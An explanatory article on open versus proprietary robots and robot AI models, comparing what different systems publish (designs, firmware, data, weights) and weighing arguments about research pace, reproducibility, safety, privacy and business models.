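# Open and proprietary robots and robot models: effects on research pace, reproducibility and safety

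## What can be open or closed in a robot

Open robotics means publishing a robot's designs, control software, training data or AI models so that anyone may use and change them. In closed, or proprietary, robotics, one organisation owns those things and decides who may use, inspect or alter them. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether publication speeds up research and makes results easier to check, and whether it makes robots safer or mostly helps people who want to do harm.

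Much of that argument is muddled, because hardly any robot is entirely open or entirely closed. In one common laboratory set-up, for example, an AI model called π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, controls a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm from a German manufacturer. Franka keeps the arm's design and internal controller private but publishes the software library that other programs use to command it. Physical Intelligence adapted the model to this arm using DROID, a public dataset that university teams recorded. It publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, but not the recordings from its own robots that it also used to train the model.

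### The layers

The lowest layer is the physical design: drawings of the parts, circuit board designs, a parts list and building instructions. Anyone who has these can build the robot, make a new motor controller when the old one burns out, or lengthen an arm, instead of having to buy the robot and send it back for repair.

The usual standard for open hardware is the Open Source Hardware Association's *Open Source Hardware (OSHW) Definition 1.0*. It requires that anyone be allowed to study, modify, distribute, make and sell the design. The files must be in the format an engineer would use to change them, such as a CAD program's native format. Printer-ready artwork for a circuit board is not an acceptable substitute, because a factory can make the board from it but an engineer cannot easily use it to redesign the board. The licence also may not exclude any field of use (the definition's example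 is nuclear research), so a licence that forbade people to mount weapons on a robot would fail.

Firmware is the software inside the motor controllers and sensors. Users can send commands and observe the results without its source code, but they need the code to change how a joint responds to a command or see how a sensor corrects its own readings. In *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI*, a 2026 post on the ROS community's forum, the developer of a small wheeled robot called 3we argues that this access matters a great deal. Robots often learn in a simulator and then fail in a real hallway. Closing that gap requires matching the simulator to the machine in sensor noise, motor behaviour and timing, and closed firmware hides these details. Another forum member replied that no simulator could capture them anyway. A motion sensor takes a thousand or more readings a second, and its error drifts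 with the heat of the robot's body and the humidity of the air, so engineers simulate only the few effects that matter for the task. The developer conceded the point. Open firmware therefore removes one of several obstacles to matching the simulator to the robot. The same critic added that open hardware and firmware are usually not state of the art, and the developer accepted this limitation in exchange for a robot that other people can rebuild.

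Middleware sits above the firmware and passes messages between a robot's sensors, motors and programs. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is the best-known example. A published interface at this level lets outsiders do a surprising amount even when everything beneath it is closed. RoboVerse's *Unitree RL*, a set of instructions from an outside project, explains how to train a walking program for the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and run it on the real robot. For Unitree's lighter R1, MyBotShop's *Unitree R1* page links to open-source development kits and a downloadable model of the body for use in simulators. With these, outsiders can give the robot a new gait but can't redesign its hardware.

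The remaining layers concern the robot's learned behaviour. Demonstration data are recordings of people steering a robot through tasks. Anyone who has them can train a different model or look for situations the recordings don't cover. Model weights are the numbers a network has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model and adapt it. Anyone with the training code, data and enough computing power can repeat the training or change its method.

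Each layer can have its own licence, and often should. The 3we developer warns that Apache 2.0, a popular software licence, leaves manufacturers unsure of their legal position on circuit boards, and instead uses a CERN licence written for hardware. A model's code and weights can also have different licences. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of software projects, lists the code for π0.5 under Apache 2.0, while the copy of the weights at Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* is tagged with Google's Gemma licence, which prohibits certain uses.

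### From shared plumbing to learned behaviour

These layers became open at different times. In 2000 researchers at the University of Southern California began Player, a server that gave programs a common interface to the sensors and motors of many different robots. ROS followed in 2007. Willow Garage, a privately funded Californian laboratory, developed it from work at Stanford, and also built the PR2 robot and gave copies to research groups. A non-profit foundation had taken over ROS by the time Willow Garage wound down in 2014. For most of this period "open robotics" meant middleware, plus hand-written packages for mapping, navigation and planning whose code others could read.

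Once a neural network controls how a robot arm moves, the source code around it explains little of the arm's behaviour, and the weights and training data become the important things to publish. Google presented its RT-2 model in 2023 but did not release the weights. In the same year, a large group of laboratories pooled their recordings as Open X-Embodiment, which academic researchers used to train OpenVLA, a model they published in 2024. Physical Intelligence released π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in February 2025.

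### How a vision-language-action model learns

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. In a vision-language-action model, or VLA, the policy is one large neural network. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)* page lists the inputs as pictures from several cameras, the robot's state (where its joints are) and, optionally, a written instruction. The output is a series of numbers for the motors.

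Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, so that it can connect the word "fork" with the look of a fork. They then train it on demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Each recording is called an episode. The network receives the images, joint positions and instruction for one moment in an episode and predicts the short sequence of movements the person made next. The training program measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to another moment.

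Predicting the movements directly has a snag. If half the demonstrators reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, the average of the two goes through the cup. π0.5 gets round this with a method called flow matching. Call the recorded run of movements *a* and a batch of random noise of the same size *ε*. The training program mixes them into

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, with *τ* between 0 and 1,

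and trains the network to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movement. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in a few small steps until it arrives at one definite movement, left or right. A sister model, π0-FAST, instead cuts movements into tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. Physical Intelligence (2025) found that it followed instructions somewhat better but cost four to five times as much to run.

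Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of examples for a new task or a new embodiment, meaning a particular robot body with its joints, grippers and cameras. According to Physical Intelligence's *openpi*, the public repository for these models, the base versions learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data, whereas the company's own fine-tuning experiments with π0 needed only 1 to 20 hours of data. The user converts the recordings to a common format, computes the usual range of each joint so that all the numbers are on one scale, and continues the training. The user then starts a server that receives the robot's pictures and sends back movements. Running the model requires a graphics card with more than 8 GB of memory. Light fine-tuning, which trains small additions to the network, requires more than 22.5 GB, and full fine-tuning more than 70 GB. Physical Intelligence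 built π0 for its own robots and tells users that it "may or may not work for you".

Most humanoids instead learn to walk by reinforcement learning. A simulated robot tries millions of movements, and a formula called the reward scores each attempt. This requires no demonstrations, so the valuable parts are the reward and the simulator settings. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, publishes training code for its robot but warns in its *Custom Motion Control Development and Deployment Guide* that the reward settings do not guarantee a stable walk and that users will have to adjust them. A company can publish all its training code and still withhold the knowledge needed to make it work.

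### What "open weights" leaves out

For ordinary software, "open source" has a settled meaning, and the source code is the form in which a programmer would change the program. When the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, began writing *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, nobody had a clear answer to what the equivalent form was for a trained network. The finished definition requires a developer to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a full account of how the data were processed, but not the data themselves (BigDATAwire, 2024). In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024) called the definition terrible because, he argued, a network gets its behaviour from its training data, so the data are its source code.

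Who is right depends on what a laboratory wants to do. If it wants π0.5 to fold its own towels, it starts from the weights and has little use for thousands of hours of other people's recordings. It would need those recordings to find out why the policy picks up knives by the blade.

"Open weights", the more modest label, means that the developer has published the model's learned numbers for download, whether or not the data and training code come with them. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"* describes it as a middle ground for developers who cannot or will not release their data. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 is an open-weights model. The company published the base weights, several versions adapted to common robots, and code for fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face, it did not release the parts of the original system for predicting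 subtasks, turning actions into tokens, and reinforcement learning. The company describes the repository's recipe for training on the public DROID data as an approximate version of the one it used.

### Steps of access to a model

Weights are also the layer where a developer has the most choice about who gets access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places language and image models released from 2018 to 2022 on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The same scale fits robot models with small changes.

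At the closed end, only the developer's staff can run the model, and outsiders see videos the developer picks. Trusted-tester access is the next level, where selected partners use an unpublished model on the developer's terms. A paid or free interface opens the model to far more people while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send inputs and receive outputs, and the developer can log their activity, limit their request rate or cut off their access. A moving arm needs commands faster than a slow network can deliver them, so an interface suits a model that plans the robot's next step better than one that drives its joints.

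When a developer releases a model's weights, users no longer have to wait, and the developer loses control of the model. Anyone can run it offline and study it closely, but the developer can hardly track misuse, and users can remove safety filters. In the most open case, the developer publishes everything, including the data and the training code, so outsiders can in principle repeat the whole training.

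Solaiman counts staged release as a separate level because a developer can move along the gradient over time. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months while studying the risks. Stability AI first offered its Stable Diffusion image model only on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman concludes that restricting who may download a model is an unreliable technical barrier, though it still slows sharing.

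Google DeepMind's robot models fall on several different steps. Parada (2026) announced the family in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. Its planning model is open to developers through an interface, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, while Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* page lists the version that runs on the robot itself as "Trusted testers". Because that version has to be on the tester's own machine, the company relies on the kind of access control that Solaiman thought prone to leaks. Parada (2026) introduced a newer generation in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November.

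### Six systems, layer by layer

The table compares these two models with four robots. The SO-101, from The Robot Studio and Hugging Face, is a small desktop arm that people print and assemble themselves. RP1 is a humanoid from the Chinese start-up RoboParty, and the table shows its status as of mid-October 2026. A dash marks a layer that a model on its own does not have.

| System | Physical design | Firmware | Middleware and interfaces | Demonstration data | Model weights | Training code |
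|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm | Open | Closed, inside bought-in motors | Open | Many public sets from users | Many public policies from users | Open |
| Franka Panda arm | Closed | Closed | Open command library | Public, from outside groups (DROID) | Public, from outside groups | Public, from outside groups |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Closed, apart from a body model for simulators | Closed | Open development kit | Some public sets | Factory controller closed; public walking policies exist | Public |
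| RP1 humanoid | Published; circuit boards as production data | Published | Deployment guide missing | None listed | None for the 28-axis version | Published, except for the 28-axis version |
| π0.5 | – | – | Open | Company's own recordings closed | Open | Fine-tuning code open; parts of the method withheld |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | – | – | Planning model through an interface | Closed | Closed | Closed |

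The Franka and G1 rows show why closed machines are so common in open research. Outsiders needed only one published interface to build the items on the right-hand side of the table.

### Checking a claim: RP1

RoboParty showed RP1 at the IROS robotics conference in Pittsburgh on 28 September 2026 and launched it in mid-October as a "full-stack open-source" humanoid, under the title *No More Black Boxes* (2026). Before the launch, Łysoń (2026) wrote in *Pierwszy taki robot na świecie*, a report for the Polish magazine CHIP, that the openness was still mainly a promise. Łysoń also qualified the company's claim to be first, because Berkeley Humanoid Lite and Stanford's ToddlerBot were already open humanoids. In Łysoń's view, RoboParty could fairly claim to be attempting to combine openness with a much more athletic machine.

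To test the phrase "full-stack", one can go through the layers and ask what a stranger could do with the files alone. EconoTimes' *RoboParty Opens RP1 Humanoid Designs and Software for Researchers* (2026) did some of this on 16 October. The hardware repository held mechanical source files and drawings, wiring information, parts lists and production data for the circuit boards. Other repositories covered firmware, the motor units and training tools. The mechanical files are what OSHWA's definition calls for, but production data for a board meet it only if the editable layout is included, so a careful buyer should look for that layout first.

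The gaps were in the software. The guide for installing software on the physical robot still read "Coming soon", and for the 28-axis version RoboParty had published neither a default policy nor the task set-up for training one. Those are serious omissions in a humanoid. When visitors at IROS pushed and kicked RP1 to see whether it would fall, a trained controller kept it upright as much as its 160 newton-metre joints did. Anyone who builds the 28-axis robot from the drawings has to train a controller to balance it. Only EconoTimes, a small outlet, reported these gaps, and its report covers the first day or so of the release. RoboParty had announced further files for later in the year.

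RoboParty's previous humanoid followed the same pattern. In the introduction to *ROBOTO_ORIGIN*, RoboParty wrote that it had opened the robot's entire development process, including training and deployment, but also that it would "gradually add the motion control algorithms". The page for ROBOTIS's *Open-source humanoid robot project 'AI Sapiens'* also has sections marked "Coming soon". Releasing in stages is reasonable for a machine still in development, but "full-stack" then describes what the developer plans to release, and a laboratory choosing a platform is better off judging by the files already released. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* announcement, from May 2026, gives some idea of what a complete release includes. It lists hardware files, training environments, assembly documents, the software that runs on the robot, and tools for measuring how the real motors behave so that the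 simulator can match them.

The files alone do not give a laboratory a robot. InternetUA's *RoboParty представила людиноподібного робота RP1 для розробників і дослідників* (2026) reported on 18 October that RoboParty had not announced a price, delivery date or terms of sale, and that anyone building from the files would still have to find the motors, electronics, batteries and specialised tools. No independent test results for RP1 had appeared by then.

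## The case for open robots and models

Advocates of open robotics think developers should publish by default. Some mainly want faster progress, and Physical Intelligence gave reasons of that sort when it published π0. Others make the bolder claim that openness makes robots safer. Palma (2026) argues for that claim step by step in *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe*. Palma works for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download.

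### Why Physical Intelligence published π0

Physical Intelligence (2025) wrote in its release note that some of the hardest problems in robot learning still lay ahead and that the field would have to work on them together. Open language models had led to what the company called a "Cambrian explosion" of new applications and research methods, and it hoped for something similar in robotics. It also hoped that people would share larger datasets, and it asked everyone who tried the model to send feedback.

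Chelsea Finn, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave more practical reasons in a podcast interview, No Priors' *The Robotics Revolution, with Physical Intelligence’s Cofounder Chelsea Finn* (2025). The company expects its models to get much better and to need sturdier robots and people who know how to use them, so it is helping to develop both now. It even gives its robot designs to hardware manufacturers, which shocks people who ask about its intellectual property. Openness also helps with hiring, because good researchers want credit for their work. Finn was not very worried about competitors and saw a bigger risk that nobody would solve the problem at all.

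Karol Hausman, another founder, added a reason in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. A developer can't predict what a newly trained model will be able to do, so somebody has to test it, and publishing it brings in many more testers. Outsiders tried the company's models on driving, surgical robots and farm work, a wider range than the company had imagined. Hausman did not suggest that anyone had used a model on a patient, and also said that tasks where a failure could be catastrophic were perhaps not the best ones for deployment yet. But once the weights are public, the developer can only advise against uses it considers too risky. In 2011, the legal scholar Ryan Calo was already writing about who should be responsible for what users do with an open robot.

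None of these reasons concerns safety, and most of them suit a young field where there is little money to be made. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) compared the future of robotics to language apps, whose makers call someone else's model over the internet. In October, the company began offering such a service. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload their recordings, fine-tune the latest models on computers that the company manages, and usually run them there too. The announcement links to open code only for π0 and π0.5.

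The company still says that it learns from every use of its models. A hosted service lets it do so without a public release, and also sends customers' recordings to its computers. Its example therefore supports openness at an early stage better than openness as a permanent rule.

### Science and outside inspection

Palma begins with a question that people ask at almost every robotics conference, which is whether easier access will help people with bad intentions. Palma accepts that it sometimes will, as with the internet, GPS and every other important technology. Palma thinks the useful question is which arrangement gives society the best chance of catching problems early and holding people to account.

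Someone outside the original laboratory must be able to confirm a scientific result, and nobody can if the weights, data and training code all stay inside a company. Palma calls a closed robotics paper "closer to a press release than a contribution to the science". Universities also end up teaching students about systems that they cannot evaluate.

π0 only partly meets this demanding standard. Outsiders can test the finished model on a new table with new cups, but they can't repeat the training without the company's unpublished recordings. Outsiders can also test a closed model that its developer hosts, but the developer may change the model between tests or withdraw access after an unflattering result.

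Second, outside inspection finds faults. Palma thinks secrecy mostly hinders regulators, auditors and academics, who can examine only what a company lets them see, while people who want to do harm don't wait for permission or public approval. Courts and agencies then have to rely on companies' reports about themselves.

Palma supports this step partly with a timeline of technologies that people expected to cause disaster if they were open. Those fears were mostly wrong. But Palma, who advocates openness, chose the examples and describes the list as incomplete, so it can't show how often such fears come true. The comparison with cryptography deserves more attention.

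### The comparison with cryptography

Palma points out that cipher designers who published their methods and invited the world to break them won out over those who kept their methods secret and asked customers to trust them. Palma expects open designs to win in robotics too.

A cipher can stay secure after its method is published because the key is separate. The key is a long random number that each user keeps secret and can replace if it leaks. A robot policy has no such key, so anyone who downloads the weights has everything needed to run it.

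The value of inspecting a robot model's weights depends on who is trying to misuse the robot. An intruder who wants to make somebody else's robot misbehave can use open weights to search at leisure for a picture or phrase that sends the arm the wrong way. Researchers can run the same search and warn people, so inspection has some value in this case. It doesn't help if the robot's owner wants to use it to carry a bomb, because the policy can do that in the same way it carries a parcel, with no fault for researchers to find.

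Faults are also harder to repair in a model than in ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a bug by changing a few lines, but a trained network has no faulty line, so the developer usually has to train it further. Then everyone who holds a copy, or a model fine-tuned from it, has to install the new version, and the developer doesn't know who all of them are. A company that hosts its model can replace it for every customer overnight. Palma counts mandatory updates among the dangers of closed robots, but they are also the quickest way to repair a fault in every machine.

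Supporters of openness can reasonably reply that ciphers have the same problem. Devices often go on using a broken cipher for years, yet cryptographers still prefer published methods. Open projects can also send out signed updates that most users will accept. And much of a robot does have keys, in the form of passwords and certificates that determine who may send it commands. The comparison therefore holds well for firmware and middleware, but only partly for model weights, because it leaves out owners who mean harm.

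### Scarce motors and cheap robots

Palma argues that a malicious owner can't do much with software alone. Code takes seconds to download, but the owner would also need motors, batteries, a factory and years of industrial experience. LeRobot, Hugging Face's free collection of robot-learning software, provides tools and data, but users have to find their own robots. Restricting research code wouldn't make the hardware or experience any harder to get, and would mostly hinder the people who study the risks.

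Hugging Face, however, is trying to make the hardware less scarce. Sequoia Capital's *Building the “App Store” for Robots*, an interview with Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, describes a plan to turn millions of software developers into roboticists, partly through affordable hardware. The company has sold close to 10,000 units of its small desktop robot, Reachy Mini, according to Turing Post. It has also published a blueprint for a robot system that folds T-shirts, which Palma recommends and which is meant to spare other people the trial and error. Scarcity of hardware and experience will provide less protection if these efforts succeed.

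The best reply to safety concerns about open robots is that cheap robots are mostly weak. A desktop robot or a printed arm with hobby motors can't carry much or hit very hard, and strong, fast machines may stay expensive for a long time. This argument is convincing when someone wants to build a powerful humanoid from parts, but less so when someone buys one. Unitree already sells the G1 with an open development kit, so a buyer gets the motors and batteries with the robot. The buyer still needs a policy for the intended task, and open weights can supply much of that.

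The argument from scarcity is strongest where no suitable robot is for sale, and it weakens as the market grows. Palma can still argue that a buyer has to get the robot from someone, and that a check should happen when the buyer gets it.

### The comparison with gene synthesis

Palma uses biology as a model for such a check, citing an article in the journal *Science*. According to Palma, biosecurity researchers concluded that the best controls on dangerous biology are screening and record-keeping when someone makes the genetic material, and that restrictions on publishing are less effective. Palma concludes more generally that where a technology has a physical chokepoint, safety rules belong there.

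A laboratory that needs a stretch of DNA usually orders it from a specialised supplier. The supplier can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens, look into the customer and keep a record. This works because the supplier can tell from the order what the customer wants to make.

An order for motors shows very little about how they will be used. The same motor might go into a robot arm, a camera mount or a conveyor belt, many ordinary shops sell it, and there is no list of dangerous motors to check the order against. Robots also differ from DNA because their owners can install a new policy years after the sale, whereas a DNA sequence is fixed when the supplier makes it. Even a seller who checks every customer carefully can't know what a robot will be able to do later, which matters more as robots become general-purpose.

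Palma's side could answer that the check should apply to whole machines. Far fewer companies make strong humanoids than make motors, and those companies could record who buys their robots. Export rules for machine tools already work somewhat like this, with limits based on performance. An armed robot also needs a gun or explosives, which most governments control whether a person or a robot will carry them. These are sensible replies, and they make weapons a better point of control than motors. But such controls would do little to stop a robot from spying on a house, opening a door for a burglar or injuring someone with its own strength.

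Palma objects to secrecy as the starting point, not to all rules. Export controls, weapons treaties and policies on dual-use research (research that also has harmful or military uses) apply to robots as they do to other technologies. But these rules are easier to apply to objects than to downloads. American export rules, for example, generally don't cover software that its developer has already made public. This gap may not matter much if controls belong at the physical step, as Palma believes, but it is serious if no good physical step exists.

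### Power and private data

Palma worries more about a future in which a few companies run the robots in homes, farms and hospitals with software that nobody else can read. Those robots would depend on central services, and if one service failed or its owner changed the terms, every robot that relied on it could stop working. The Decoder's *Hugging Face warns that closed-source robots threaten user control* quotes Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying it would be "quite a scary world" if one company controlled millions of household robots. Brooks, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, makes the same case about AI generally, and warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people can't properly inspect or change the services they use.

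Published weights protect users from a company's later product decisions because nobody can recall them, which also makes them hard to repair. A farmer with a copy of π0.5 can keep running it whatever Physical Intelligence later decides to sell. This protection covers only released models. Customers who want the company's newest models depend on its servers, and Physical Intelligence reports that some early users had trouble with their network connections.

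Household robots also collect unusually intimate data. A vacuum cleaner maps the floor plan, a kitchen assistant hears conversations, and a care robot watches an elderly relative. Palma argues that closed robots send all this to company databases by default, on terms users can't meaningfully inspect.

A home robot's recordings stay in the home if the robot does its computing there and sends nothing out. Open code doesn't guarantee this, and a closed manufacturer could build such a robot too. But openness lets an expert check that the robot behaves this way, which is useful because most owners couldn't check for themselves.

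Open data also creates a privacy problem. Robots learn household tasks from recordings of households, and advocates of openness want people to publish more of them. Far more strangers can watch a recording in a public dataset than one in a company's database, and its owner can't withdraw copies that others have made. Palma could fairly reply that contributors choose to publish, while a patient may have had no say about the care robot. Consent from everyone recorded is therefore essential, but Palma's essay does not discuss how to obtain it.

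### What the advocates stand to gain

Hugging Face benefits when developers publish models, because its business is built around hosting them. It also sells robots, and Delangue's warning about household robots came as the company was promoting Reachy Mini. The company makes its case to governments too, and its *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) summarises a submission in favour of open AI. Companies can use openness as cover for their business interests, just as Delangue told Turing Post they can use safety.

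Physical Intelligence gained users, testers and goodwill from a free model before it had anything to sell. Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company was in talks in October 2026 to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, and still had no revenue. The new hosted service had increased investors' interest. This is a good reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

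The worry about concentrated power now applies to Hugging Face too. In September 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. If Nvidia broke that promise, other sites could host copies of the models, but Hugging Face's 18 million users would have to find them. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

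## The case for keeping robots and models closed

Companies usually give their reasons for keeping robot models closed in model cards (short documents on a model's uses and limits), sign-up pages, and remarks to customers and investors, and rarely in essays. A developer may want to test a model with partners it knows, or be able to update and withdraw it later. It may need to earn back the cost of data and hardware, or want to design the robot's body and model to fit each other. Some of these reasons justify keeping a model closed for a few months, and others for much longer.

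### Testing with known partners

A language model writes much the same text on any computer, but the harm a robot policy can do depends on the robot it controls. A movement that is harmless in a desktop arm can break someone's wrist when a humanoid makes it. A developer that publishes weights can't know which robots people will connect them to. Google DeepMind invites people to join a waiting list on its sign-up page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, but warns there that it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot.

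Google DeepMind's own tests of the version of Gemini Robotics that runs on the robot itself cover only part of the problem. They measured things like collision rates and quality of motion on particular robots, mostly two-armed machines that stand in one place. The company treats the risks of robots that move around as outside the model's scope, and it advises users to add a second model that reasons about safety, controllers that plan collision-free movements, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. An industrial partner has engineers who can add these safeguards, but a hobbyist who downloads the weights may not.

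Partners also help a developer decide what to test. Google DeepMind (2025) drew on its trusted testers' real uses when it designed some of its internal benchmarks.

Google DeepMind gave different groups access to different parts of Gemini Robotics 2. The planning model, ER 2, is the most widely available. A developer streams video to it and gives it a list of actions the robot can perform. ER 2 chooses an action, checks whether it worked, and tries again or moves on. Google lets developers pair it with any VLA, which could include an open one such as π0.5. Under the terms in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), users may not use the model for safety-critical purposes, such as healthcare and transport, and should be careful in commercial or public places.

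The VLA that moves the robot is available only to early-access partners, according to Parada, and the on-device version only to trusted testers. The model the company has opened, ER 2, produces only text, so a developer's own software has to carry out its plan and can refuse a dangerous step.

Google has widened access to the Gemini Robotics family since it began, but only for planning. ER 1.5, released in September 2025, was the first Gemini Robotics model to become broadly available (Byrne and Xia, 2025, *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*). The matching VLA went to partners (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*), and so did its successors. If testing were the only reason for keeping the VLAs closed, one would expect Google to release the older ones once partners had tried them.

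Runway, an American company known for AI video, introduced its robot model Praxis-1 in September 2026. Three partners ran it on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. The company then published the weights in November, as *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) describes. It is unclear whether two months was long enough to find the serious faults. Testing with partners is a reason to delay publishing a model, but not a reason to withhold it permanently.

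### Updating and withdrawing a model

Developers can repair and improve a hosted model more easily than a downloaded one because they still control it. Physical Intelligence says it can rapidly update the models behind its hosted service, and it plans to keep offering customers its newest ones.

Being able to change a model at any time helps a developer limit misuse as well as improve quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, for an earlier version, listed new kinds of jailbreak among the risks. A jailbreak is an instruction that tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules, and people keep inventing new ones.

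Some companies want to see what their robots do simply so they can improve them. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of the humanoid maker 1X, said when its home robot NEO went on sale in 2025 that the company couldn't improve the product without customers' data. His claim is plausible, even if collecting the data reduces customers' privacy.

However, these advantages depend on hosting, and not all closed models are hosted. Google DeepMind can't monitor its on-device model on a disconnected robot, and it may have to rely on an agreement with the tester to get the model back. But it can choose testers who are likely to keep such an agreement, so it still has more control than it would if it published the model.

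Not all customers want rapid updates. A factory that has spent weeks checking a robot with one version of a model has to repeat some of those checks when the model changes. The developer can keep the old version running for that factory, but then the factory also keeps the old version's faults.

### Paying for robot data

Robot developers have to make most of their training data, whereas developers of language models could collect much of theirs from the internet. Each hour of robot demonstrations takes about an hour of somebody's time, plus equipment. Generalist AI, an American company that builds closed robot models, reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

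If an hour of data costs roughly $50, including the operator's pay and wear on the equipment, the 10,000 hours behind Physical Intelligence's early models would have cost $500,000, and Generalist AI's collection $13.5 million. Few university groups could pay for either. Investors can, but they expect a return, and a competitor that downloads the weights gets much of the benefit without paying for the data.

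Physical Intelligence publishes some models and keeps others closed. Its public repository includes π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. In April 2026 the company described a newer model, but it does not appear to have released the weights. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model can operate an espresso machine, fold laundry and peel vegetables without extra training for each task.

The training method helps explain why a company might want to keep the model closed. Developers usually train a VLA only on good demonstrations, because a model trained on a mixture of good and bad ones learns to do something in between. Ai and colleagues instead labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. They also gave the model pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later. The model learns what both good attempts and slow, clumsy ones look like.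 On the real robot, the user asks for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes.

With this method, even failures are useful training data, including those of earlier models working on their own. A company with many robots at work could therefore collect valuable recordings every day that a laboratory with two robot arms could not. The paper explains the method in some detail, so others can try it, but they would need their own recordings and people to label them.

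The closed models also depend on open ones. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 from Gemma 3, whose weights Google publishes, and took the part that generates images of the future scene from BAGEL, another published model. Google DeepMind built its on-device robot model on its own Gemma models. Without published general models like these, Physical Intelligence would have had to train its own or pay for one before it could begin on robots.

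Google divides its robot software in a similar way. In September 2026 its robotics unit, Intrinsic, made its basic infrastructure for intelligent robots open source (Wheatley, 2026, *Google's robotics unit Intrinsic open-sources its foundational infrastructure for intelligent robots*), while the VLAs stayed closed. This makes commercial sense because free tools help more people build robots, and those people may later pay for a model to run them.

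### Open companies that closed down

Supporters of closed robotics can point to open companies that ran out of money. The laboratory Willow Garage developed ROS, its most successful product, and gave it away. In 2010 it lent PR2 robots to 11 research teams for two years, and later that year it put the robot on sale. In August 2013 most of its staff moved to Suitable Technologies, which made remote-presence robots, and Willow Garage shut down early the next year.

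Others benefited greatly. Researchers around the world went on using ROS, and former employees founded companies that made warehouse robots and delivery drones. Google bought two of the laboratory's spin-offs in 2013. The case therefore supports the narrower point that an organisation can create a great deal of value through open software and keep very little of it.

It is much less clear that openness caused the closure. The PR2 was a large research robot with a small market, and the laboratory depended on its founder, Scott Hassan, for money. Charging for ROS might have brought in some income, but it would probably have kept away many of the researchers who made ROS useful.

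K-Scale Labs, a Californian start-up, is a closer match for today's humanoid companies. It published its designs and took orders for a low-cost humanoid, then closed in November 2025 when it couldn't raise enough money to manufacture the robot. A humanoid company has to pay for parts, tooling and staff long before customers pay for robots. Investors may have worried that others would copy the designs, but they may equally have worried about a small company competing with much larger Chinese manufacturers, which would have been a problem with closed designs too.

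Closed robot companies also fail. Rethink Robotics, which made the Baxter and Sawyer factory robots, shut in 2018 after disappointing sales and the collapse of a planned takeover. Embodied, which made the children's companion robot Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after a funding round failed. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so families faced losing a robot that still worked. Embodied then opened part of the system to help owners run a replacement server themselves.

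A handful of shutdowns can't show whether open or closed companies are more likely to survive. That would require comparing open and closed companies with similar products and funding, and there may not yet be enough open humanoid companies to do so. The economic argument is more convincing for the most expensive models than for robotics in general. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then gives it away has to sell something else, such as robots or hosting.

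### Fitting the body and the model together

Some companies want to control the whole robot for technical reasons. When the humanoid maker Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that Figure could not outsource its robots' AI, just as it could not outsource their hardware. Tesla designs both the body and the AI of its Optimus humanoid.

The technical argument for developing a robot and its policy within one company is sound. A policy learns how quickly a particular motor responds and what a particular camera sees when the hand blocks the view. If the hardware team moves that camera, the policy may need new demonstrations. When the hardware and policy teams work for the same company, they can agree on the change in advance, or move the camera to an angle that helps the policy learn better.

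But other closed developers are trying the opposite approach. Skild AI is building one model to control many kinds of robot, and Google DeepMind says its models suit any robot body. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that DeepMind ran one trained version of its model on the Apollo 2 humanoid with two makes of hand, and on a pair of Franka arms. Apptronik makes Apollo 2, so the body and the model come from separate companies that share information as partners.

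Google DeepMind's on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The company demonstrated this on robots including the SO-101, a printable arm whose design anyone can download, so a closed model can evidently work with open hardware.

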